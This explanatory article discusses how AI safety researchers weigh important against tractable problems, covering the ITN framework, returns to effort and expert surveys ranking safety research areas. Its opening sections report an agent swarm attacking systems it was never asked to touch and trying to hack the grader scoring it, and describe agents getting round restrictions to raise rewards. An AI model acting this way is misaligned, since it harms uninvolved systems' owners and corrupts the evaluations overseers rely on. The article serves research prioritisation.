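# Tractable versus important problems in AI safety research: how to choose an agenda when the two diverge

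## What AI safety researchers choose between

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. Its central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The field's open problems vary widely. Some can be stated mathematically, and a mathematician would know when someone had solved them. Others, such as which policies would make a catastrophe less likely, have no agreed method, and two competent people may work on one for a year and still disagree about whether they have learned anything. Researchers have to choose among these problems, and the easiest to make progress on may not be the ones whose solution would do the most good.

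### Why the stakes may include human survival

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They score a system's outputs and adjust its internal numbers so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the engineers want. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, thinks the resulting problem is clearest in agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own. According to Inc. Russia's summary of his view, agents earn rewards for finishing tasks and gradually find ways to score higher, including by getting round restrictions or exploiting errors in the scoring.

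In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He also argues that AI systems that help build their successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them.

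The argument about survival extends this reasoning to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers usually find faults in a machine by watching it fail, and then repair it. A superintelligence with the wrong aims might secure computing power and infrastructure and resist repair, so people might have no chance to correct it after the first serious failure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, holds the starkest version of this view, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding (MIRI, 2025). Christiano's estimate is lower. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and described the figures as personal judgement.

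Such worries have spread beyond nonprofits. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems (Hadas Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN, 2026). Other experts disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and thinks centralised control of AI is the bigger danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Anyone who shares his view will rank AI safety problems differently.

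The broadest evidence on expert opinion comes from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it asked how likely future AI progress was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of about 18%. People often shorten this to a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, which leaves out the loss of power. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, so those who answered may differ from those who did not. Wording also had a large effect on other answers. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it is a poor guide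 to how large the danger is.

### Who does the work

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, did mainly technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and now works mostly to warn the public and help governments stop the race to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. It studied large questions about humanity's future and helped start the fields of AI alignment and AI governance before it closed in April 2024. The frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems and employ their own safety researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI and funds outside research. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced an alignment fund of over £15 million, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced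 another $7.5 million for it.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has paid for AI safety work since 2015. Its largest technical safety grant is a $160 million commitment to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 by researchers from the UK institute and from Timaeus, a smaller alignment group (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026; Resolution's launch post). Resolution looks for principled reasons, from both theory and experiment, to expect that an AI system will stay aligned. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the rest depends on hiring and the need for computing power. MIRI, by contrast, expected to spend about $7.1 million in all of 2025. A funder's view of which problems deserve attention can therefore change what a good part of the field works on.

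### Four kinds of question

In a post on its plans for the year, MIRI (2013) sorted its research into expository, strategic and "Friendly AI" work. Friendly AI was its term for a self-improving AI with humane values. MIRI divided the problems of designing one into math problems, which researchers could already state precisely, and philosophy problems, which they could not. Open questions in AI safety can now be classified as strategic, philosophical, mathematical or experimental. This classification omits expository work, because it explains what researchers already know, and adds experiments, which MIRI did not include but which now need their own category.

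Strategic questions concern how AI will develop and which actions would improve the outcome. For example, MIRI has recently worked on whether it would be possible to monitor the computing power that goes into frontier AI. Answering this question requires combining chip engineering, law, and guesses about how rival governments would behave.

MIRI's example of a philosophical question is how to extrapolate human values, which roughly means working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Before anyone can build a system to pursue extrapolated values, someone has to define them and say whether people who disagree now would come to want the same things.

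Mathematical questions can be stated precisely. MIRI's example is the Löbian obstacle, which arises in logic when a program that reasons by formal proof has to justify handing control to a rewritten version of itself.

Researchers study experimental questions by observing how actual systems behave. The one that matters most to Resolution is whether the alignment that researchers observe in situations they control, such as training and testing, carries over to long tasks in the real world. They can investigate part of this directly by training a model under one set of conditions and observing it under another. For much of the field's history, there was little worth observing. Amodei says that slowing down to study the alignment risks of the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models offer "an almost endless gold mine of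 insight".

The borders between the four kinds are loose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, labelled a paper on how fast an AI might improve itself as an open problem in Friendly AI, while a colleague reviewing the year's work for MIRI classed it as strategy. Questions can also move from one kind to another. MIRI hoped that every philosophy problem in its field would in time become a math problem, as happened with information when Claude Shannon defined it mathematically in 1948. The experimental question about training can also be approached mathematically, by trying to prove that a given training method leads to safe behaviour instead of running it to see.

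A research agenda is a chosen set of such problems together with a reason why solving them would help. People dispute the reason. The outline in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* includes a section on the questions "Why these problems? Why now?", and the short answer is that early theoretical work will make it easier to design aligned systems later. Resolution has a different kind of reason, which is that its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They therefore pursue many at once and expect that some, perhaps all, will fail.

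### A theorem and a question about publishing

Suppose a researcher has a year to work on one of two problems. The first is mathematical, and the task is to find a way of reasoning that would let a program approve a successor that reasons as it does. The obstacle is that no consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The second problem is to find out whether publishing safety research speeds up dangerous AI.

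The theorem is easier to work on. Its statement defines what would count as an answer, and researchers can build on decades of results in logic. Other people can check a proof line by line, whatever they believe about AI. When an attempt fails, someone can usually point to the step where it went wrong.

The question about publishing is harder to answer, as reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. In this method, people judge a model's answers and engineers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Resolution's founders call it today's primary alignment technique. Christiano worked on it before it became an important part of ChatGPT's development, so research on getting models to do what people want contributed to one of the best-known AI products. Whether the world is safer as a result depends on how soon the companies would have found the method anyway and how their models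 would have behaved without it, neither of which anyone can test.

Yet an answer would bear on nearly everything else the field produces, including the theorem. A researcher who posts useful proofs online may do harm on balance if publication mainly helps companies build more powerful systems sooner, but secrecy is the more harmful choice if publication mainly helps people make those systems safe. The theorem has a narrower reach because it helps only if future AI systems are enough like idealised proof-writing programs for it to apply, and today's neural networks are not much like that. The strategic question could still turn out to be minor, since it would hardly matter who was right if open publication changed the pace of AI by only a few days. But institutions have to act on some answer in the meantime. Resolution's answer is to publish openly and quickly by default, after a "dual-use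 review" that checks for results that could also serve harmful ends.

Researchers feel this tension in their own work. In 2026 a group that studies agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making as a basis for alignment, joined Resolution to work on trust and game theory, among other topics. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a member of the group writes that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that efforts to delay or stop the race generally deserve higher priority. The same member also sees value in continuing to "chip away" at the knowledge that alignment needs, so the group will carry on with the mathematics.

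### Where importance and ease coincide, and where formality misleads

Important problems are often tractable too. Coefficient Giving (2025) gives lead poisoning as an example from public health. Around a million deaths a year are attributable to lead, and after researchers found it in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food authority acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. Lead is a favourable case because a blood test shows whether a programme has worked. For goals such as lowering the chance of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving relies more on intermediate aims and qualitative comparison. AI safety also has candidates for problems that are both important and tractable. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models, then finding out why a swarm of agents turned to hacking is important work that they can start today.

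A problem can be formal without being tractable. A problem is formal if it has a precise mathematical statement, and tractable if added effort brings progress. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running. For the same reason, no program can determine, for every possible AI program, whether it will at some point take a forbidden action. That task is easy to state, but no amount of talent or computing power will complete it.

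Informal work, on the other hand, can be quick. In the second half of 2013, MIRI published 16 interviews with experts in fields such as computer hardware and automated reasoning. Each took only a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth analysis post. One conversation will answer an informal question such as what a chip researcher expects of future chips. The question of when AI will overtake people is also informal, but MIRI found that its interviews shifted its views on questions that big only slightly.

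When a problem is neither hopeless nor easy, its tractability depends largely on how a researcher frames it. Resolution's researchers are interested in asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some algorithms that learn by trial and reward, but not for neural networks, and the researchers are not attempting to produce them for neural networks. They plan instead to prove guarantees that rest on assumptions about the training process, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. This makes the mathematics feasible, but the assumptions may not strictly hold for any system that a company builds.

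## How importance and tractability are defined and combined

A researcher choosing between a theorem and a question about publishing is weighing a modest gain that is fairly likely against a large one that may never come. Many people in AI safety make such comparisons with the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework, which comes from philanthropy. According to the EA Forum page *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it informally around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014.

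### Three factors that multiply

What the researcher wants to know is a problem's marginal value, which is the good that one more person or one more dollar would do. This is hard to guess directly, so the framework breaks it into three easier guesses. Importance is how much good a full solution would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by a careers charity, defines each factor as a ratio:

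(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra researcher) = good done ÷ extra researcher

When the factors are multiplied, "share solved" cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and so does "% increase in resources". Adding one researcher to a problem that already has 20 is a 5% increase. If each 1% increase solves 0.1% of the problem, the new researcher solves 0.5% of it. If a full solution is worth 100 units of good, that contribution is worth half a unit.

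The formula is true by definition because the units cancel whatever the numbers are. Fin Moorhouse (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that the formula alone therefore gives no information about the prospects for future work. A forecast also needs an assumption about how progress changes as resources grow.

### Logarithmic returns

The usual assumption is that every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, whether the field grows from 10 researchers to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Call that share f. Growing from R₀ researchers to R takes log₂(R/R₀) doublings, so the share solved along the way is

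f × log₂(R/R₀) = f × ln(R/R₀) / ln 2

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.69. Economists would call this pattern logarithmic returns. The slope of the curve at R is f/(R ln 2), which is roughly the share that one more researcher solves. Multiplying by S, the value of a full solution, gives

marginal value ≈ S × f / (R ln 2)

S represents importance, f represents tractability and 1/R represents neglectedness. The approximation is good as long as one person is a small part of the total.

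Suppose solving a strategic problem, A, is worth ten times as much as solving a mathematical problem, B, but doubling the effort on each solves only a tenth as large a share of A as of B.

| | Value of full solution (S) | Share solved per doubling (f) | Researchers now (R) | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 100 | 1% | 20 | 0.072 |
| Problem B | 10 | 10% | 20 | 0.072 |
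| Problem A with fewer people | 100 | 1% | 5 | 0.29 |

If A and B each have 20 researchers, the next person does equal good on either problem. If A has only five and B still has 20, the next person does four times as much good on A. That advantage shrinks as people join A and disappears once A also has 20. The argument that strategy is neglected therefore applies only to where the next few people should go, and it can stop being true after a round of hiring.

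Some evidence suggests that real fields behave this way. Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources devoted to them grow exponentially. Resources that grow exponentially double at regular intervals, so steady output implies that each doubling produces about the same number of discoveries. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though the easy discoveries running out may not be the only cause.

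Crowding may matter less in young fields than the formula implies. Cotton-Barratt also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If AI safety still follows the square root, having five researchers on A instead of 20 would double the value of the next one instead of quadrupling it. As Cotton-Barratt says, the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough stand-in for progress.

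The theory behind the pattern assumes conditions that AI safety may not meet. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field contains many problems whose difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), that hard problems are neither more nor less valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. People who worry that researchers neglect important problems because those problems are hard reject the second condition. Anyone who thinks the field has one core problem, and that little else counts until somebody solves it, rejects the third.

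### How far tractability can vary

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) opens with an imaginary conversation. One person says that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B. The other replies that A might be 100 times less tractable, so B still deserves serious resources. Kwa thinks this reply is a much stronger claim than it seems.

The baseline in this argument is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so reaching 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources. Few solvable problems are that hard. Kwa thinks that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than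 the baseline would be solved by the next doubling, and people rarely find such a problem that is also large and neglected. Most candidate problems therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling. Kwa's looser estimate is that tractability varies by two to three orders of magnitude, while the scoring tables of 80,000 Hours span eight for importance and six for neglectedness.

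If that is right, importance and neglectedness will often determine which problem to choose. Someone who believes that a strategic question matters 10,000 times as much as a theorem, and that equally few people work on each, would have to show that the strategic question is exceptionally hard to justify choosing the theorem on grounds of tractability.

Kwa names several ways in which a problem can be exceptional. It may have no solution even in principle, like predicting for every possible program whether it will ever take a forbidden action. There may be no known plan for solving it. Or returns may not be logarithmic. When people clear a heap of rubbish, for example, each load takes about the same effort from first to last, so the number of people already clearing it hardly matters.

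Some problems also have thresholds. In a reply to Kwa's post, Cotton-Barratt called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption for when one knows nothing about a problem's structure. He gave COVID vaccines as a case where people did know something. When the disease appeared, increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced a vaccine and delivered it to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Monitoring the computing power behind frontier AI may have a similar structure. A few more policy papers may achieve very little until governments pay for inspectors, though early papers can be worth writing if they help persuade governments to do so.

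For AI safety, the most doubtful assumption is that the problems have already been screened. Kwa's range covers problems that people spend time analysing, and people usually drop the hopeless ones first. One commenter imagined a high school student facing every kind of mathematical problem, from a long multiplication that takes 10 hours to a research question far ahead of its time that takes 100,000. These times span four orders of magnitude, which falls to two only after the easiest and hardest cases are removed. In AI safety, some problems stay on the list because so much depends on them, whether or not anyone has found a way to make progress. Another commenter quotes Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, as saying that the institute sees no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. For a problem like that, a tractability far below 1% per doubling is quite possible.

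Neglect can be a warning sign. A commenter who looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to send the money. If only two people are working on a strategic question, it may be an overlooked opportunity, or many others may have tried it briefly and given up, and the number of current researchers is the same either way.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

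*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) lists fusion power, machine superintelligence and a concrete description of human values as problems whose difficulty people do not know even to within a factor of ten. By contrast, a planner can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop. The post shows that this much uncertainty about difficulty is enough to produce logarithmic returns, at least in expectation.

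The model gives each problem a threshold, D. Work that stops short of D achieves nothing, and work that reaches D solves the whole problem. Nobody knows where D lies. Suppose a researcher is confident only that it is somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, and gives equal odds to each factor of ten: one third for 10 to 100, one third for 100 to 1,000 and one third for 1,000 to 10,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time the field has spent z is

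ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of z adds the same amount to the chance of success, ln 2 / ln(y/x), which in this example is 10 percentage points. Going from 50 researcher-years to 100 therefore adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000, with a tenth as much additional work. Actual progress comes in a single jump, and the curve looks smooth in advance only because nobody knows how much work it will take to reach that jump.

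The same arithmetic helps explain Kwa's narrow range. If the possible difficulties span six orders of magnitude instead of three, the chance of success per doubling falls only from 10% to 5%. Cotton-Barratt made the same point several years before Kwa in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). There, the benefit of an extra dollar is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the amount spent so far, and k measures tractability. In the simplest version, k is p/ln(y/z), where p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. Because k depends on the logarithm of y, even a very bad guess at y has a limited effect on the estimate.

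Cotton-Barratt applies a variant of the formula, with annual spending in place of z, to fusion power. Assuming $5 billion of research a year, benefits of $1 trillion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far, the expected return is about $22 for each extra dollar. If the work needed were 10,000 times past spending, the return would still be about $11, so a hundredfold error about difficulty only halves the answer. Tractability can still fall almost to zero when a problem may well be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or is plainly out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars.

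All this describes the odds before work begins. Researchers also have to decide what to do after an attempt fails. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu (2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think up new approaches and then divides effort among them. Some approaches are flawed, and a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver sees only whether an approach has succeeded yet, so after a year without success, they can't tell whether the approach is flawed or is valid but needs more time because the problem is hard.

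If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to drop an approach after enough failure and never return to it. When the difficulty is unknown, Wu proves that the best policy alternates between new approaches and old ones. Failures on several new ideas suggest that the problem is hard. But even a good idea takes a long time to succeed on a hard problem, so the first idea's early failure was weaker evidence against it than it seemed. The solver should also spend more effort on existing ideas each time before adding another. It may therefore be sensible for a research programme to return to an approach it gave up years ago, and a few failed attempts are weak grounds for calling an agenda intractable.

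### Where the formula misleads

Moorhouse's main objection concerns problems that produce value only when someone finishes solving them. Giving cash to very poor people is worth about as much for the hundredth family as for the first, whereas ninety-nine steps of a hundred-step proof are worth little if nobody finds the last one. People often describe alignment as being like the proof, and then argue that the field will fall just short of a solution unless more people join, so that almost the whole value of success depends on those additional people.

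That argument relies on a guess about how difficult the problem is. Suppose the field is going to put 1,000 researcher-years into alignment and a new group would add 100. If the problem certainly takes 1,050, it will be solved only if the group contributes. But if it could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with equal odds for each factor of ten, the group raises the chance of success by only ln(1.1)/ln(10,000), or about 1 percentage point. That increase can still justify the work if the benefit is very large, and Moorhouse recommends a "moderate fatalism" in which people expect not to make the difference but carry on because they might. However, a rival project with a smaller benefit that requires a known amount of work may now look better than it did.

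Multiplying average importance by average tractability can also give a badly wrong answer when the two depend on each other. Moorhouse imagines a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 and is almost impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about a half, so an hour's attempt seems to be worth about $250. The true figure is less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that almost nobody can solve. Alignment may be somewhat like this. If it turns out to be easy, the AI companies will probably manage it without outside help, and an extra researcher adds little. If it is extremely hard, much more is at stake, but an extra researcher will probably fail. The researcher matters most in the cases between, and the separate averages don't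 show how likely those are.

The formula also assumes that progress on a problem is good. A commenter on Kwa's post recalls the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser saying that almost all the AI governance interventions he examines are as likely to do harm as good. Estimating the size of an effect more carefully does not help much when it is unknown whether the effect is good or bad.

The estimates are also rough. 80,000 Hours rates problems on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores for the three factors. It treats a gap of four points, or a hundredfold, as reasonable grounds for preferring one problem, and a gap of three points or less as a close call. The fourfold advantage of problem A with five researchers is far too small to act on by that standard. Errors also compound, so if each of the three factors could be wrong by a factor of three, their product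 could be wrong by a factor of 27. The scores from 80,000 Hours imply that some problems are 10,000 times more pressing than others, but the charity does not take a gap that large at face value.

Much of the error comes from deciding what counts as one problem. "Combating malaria" scores better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, so a narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score better than a broad one. But broad problems can also be overrated. Someone could credit AI strategy with the entire value of avoiding a catastrophe, yet count only self-described strategy researchers as working on it, leaving out the officials, lawyers and chip engineers whose work bears on the same outcome. Strategy would then look both very important and neglected. 80,000 Hours therefore advises using the same definition of the problem for importance and for neglectedness.

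One way around these difficulties is to skip the three factors and estimate directly what a particular project would achieve. Moorhouse suggests doing this for all-or-nothing problems by estimating the value of a solution and then the chance that the extra effort will produce one. A line of attack that others have a clear reason to overlook is a promising sign. For original research, the chance of success is still largely a guess, but the guess is about something specific, such as whether two particular people can prove a particular lemma in a year.

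### Hamming and Medawar on choosing problems

Scientists had rules for choosing problems long before anyone scored them by multiplying three factors. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent much of his career at Bell Labs, gave the best-known one in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, though solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. Hamming said they were not important problems "because we do not have an attack".

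This use of "important" already includes tractability. Hamming's rule and the formula agree on teleportation, since a problem that extra work cannot advance has a marginal value of about zero, however valuable a solution would be. They differ when a problem has an attack but a poor one. In the formula, a large enough S makes up for a small f, which is why problem A tied with problem B. Hamming's rule has a cut-off, so it excludes a problem whose only attack looks hopeless, even if a solution would be very valuable.

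The Nobel-winning immunologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". In a passage that opens Taylor (1991), *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, he wrote that good scientists "study the most important problems they think they can solve", because their profession is to solve problems and nobody admires them for failing at one beyond their competence. He also objected to easy work for its own sake. In a passage quoted in Chemistry World's *Why working on something that’s just ‘interesting’ is not enough*, he warned that dull problems yield dull answers, and that interest alone doesn't justify choosing a problem, because almost any problem becomes interesting if studied deeply enough.

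This advice makes sense for one person's career. A scientist who spends thirty years on a problem with a 1% chance of success will most likely never solve it. But a funder who supports a hundred such scientists on independent problems can expect about one success, which may be worthwhile if the success is valuable enough. Medawar was also writing about what scientists admire, while the three-factor formula is meant to measure the benefit to everyone, so a problem can score well on one standard and badly on the other.

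How long researchers can wait also matters. Medawar thought it natural that some of the most important problems in biology were not yet being worked on, and biologists could leave them until better tools arrived. Hamming's advice was to keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when an attack on one of them appeared. AI safety researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot count on an attack appearing in time, so part of their job is to look for one. Kwa doubts that such a search is likely to succeed. The best step for a would-be teleportation researcher might be to study a branch of physics that could one day lead to a new theory, but most paths of that kind fail. MIRI hoped to turn each philosophical problem into a mathematical one, betting that at least one such path would work for alignment.

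## How experts rate safety problems on both scales

A funder comparing a hundred research areas cannot estimate each one from scratch but can ask specialists to rate them. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Thomas Woodside gave safety problems one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They rated only problems that researchers could study through machine-learning experiments without also making AI more capable in general. Automating moral philosophy got three dots for importance, three for neglectedness because nobody was working on it, and one for tractability. Defending models against deliberately misleading inputs also got three for importance, but one for neglectedness and two for tractability. Honesty, moral decision-making and restraint in seeking power got three for importance as well, so the importance ratings did little to separate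 the problems.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written papers in those areas, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the fields they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

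Unlike the three-factor formula, the promise score has no separate term for neglectedness. The $10 million accounts for it, because that sum would multiply a tiny field's budget several times over and hardly change a large one's. The ratings are levels of agreement, not amounts, so an area that would prevent a few hundred deaths and one that would prevent human extinction can both score 5. A promise score of 20 therefore doesn't mean that an area is twice as good a use of money as one with a score of 10.

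### The highest and lowest ratings

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The table shows the top five, the bottom three and some others relevant to choosing between tractable and important work.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
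| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 53 | Decision theory | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
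| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 70 | Limits of transformers | 2.33 | 3.67 | 8.56 | 3 |
| 74 | Double descent | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | Geometry of the training problem | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Most of the top ten areas are ways of finding out what AI systems can do or are doing. The bottom three are mathematical studies of how neural networks learn.

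The specialists generally saw no sharp conflict between importance and tractability. The two average ratings are less than a point apart in 65 of the 76 areas, and the correlation between them is about 0.5. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. Some of this agreement may be real, but respondents may also give fields they like higher ratings on both questions.

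The largest gaps are in security. Access control, which includes building narrow, checkable interfaces to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), scored two points higher on importance than on tractability. Securing the supply chain of hardware and software scored 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability, and preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers scored 4.00 and 2.75. Eliciting latent knowledge, the alignment problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, scored 4.25 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues think such areas probably need larger programmes lasting many years. Of the eight areas whose importance exceeded their tractability by at least a point, only access control and self-copying scored below the neutral 3 on tractability, so "intractable" would be too strong a word for most of them.

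The raters judged other areas to be more tractable than important. They thought $10 million would bring progress on the theoretical limits of transformers, the network design behind most language models, but doubted that this would prevent much harm. They gave similar ratings to training models to look things up in documents (2.60 for importance, 3.75 for tractability) and to double descent, a pattern in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again as it gets bigger.

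### Theory was not the easy option

Decision theory and embedded agency are the areas closest to MIRI's agent foundations. Embedded agency is the study of how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Both ranked in the lower half, along with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification. On importance, all three averaged between neutral and "agree". But the raters considered them harder to advance than tests for deception, even though a proof is easier to check than a claim that a model is deceptive. The raters evidently did not consider a problem tractable just because it was stated precisely. The $10 million in the question may partly explain this, because that money quickly buys computing power and engineers for tests but less reliably buys a new idea in logic.

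Theory more closely connected to current practice did better. The theoretical foundations of evaluation ranked 24th, with 4.07 for importance and 3.81 for tractability. Either 15 or 16 people rated it, more than rated almost any other area.

Some averages also hide disagreement. Building AI systems whose design allows people to prove things about them came 45th, with averages of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but it divided the 12 raters more than any other area. The standard deviations were about 1.6 and 1.7 on a five-point scale, so some raters gave very high marks and others very low ones. Few people would rank the area 45th themselves, and a funder might put it near the top or not fund it at all, depending on which raters they trusted.

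### Why the ranking is fragile

Only three people rated the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it the top score of 5 for importance. If one had answered 3, it would have come sixth. The case for monitoring agents is firmer, because nine people rated it and largely agreed. The case for detecting hidden abilities, including those a model conceals by deliberately underperforming on tests, is also firmer. That area came sixth, but 16 people rated it and agreed even more closely.

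Most respondents scored only their own fields. They know those fields best, but they also have reasons to want them funded, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this affected the scores. Because most respondents kept to their own fields, different areas also had different judges. If cybersecurity specialists score more harshly than model-testing specialists, their areas will rank lower regardless of merit.

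The survey's results don't cover every area of safety research. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and policy, so the survey can't help decide whether, for example, proving a theorem deserves priority over finding out if publication speeds up dangerous AI. Twenty-nine technical areas also went unranked because they lacked ratings, not because experts rated them low. These include everything under fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics, as well as testing how well AI can automate AI research, which is directly relevant to Amodei's worry about systems that help build their successors.

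Another limitation is the fixed sum of $10 million over two years, which O'Brien and colleagues chose because many funders make decisions on about that scale. They acknowledge that it counts against long-term work. It favours problems on which funding can produce progress soon. A problem that needs ten years of patient work, or one exceptional person, can get a low tractability score even if it is worth the effort. Neither rating accounts for harmful side effects. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build more capable systems, cancelling out its safety benefits.

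### Two top tens for AI security

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, made separate lists of the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities. The team came from the research institute RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of 68 projects, seven others estimated how much effort each would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. The team then calculated

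cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

where the added 1 stands for the new project. All three factors of the ITN framework are there in some form. Before averaging importance, the team converted the marks from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one person's 5 counts as much as ten people's 4s. This comes nearer than a five-point scale to how widely importance may really vary, but it gives a few enthusiasts a lot of influence.

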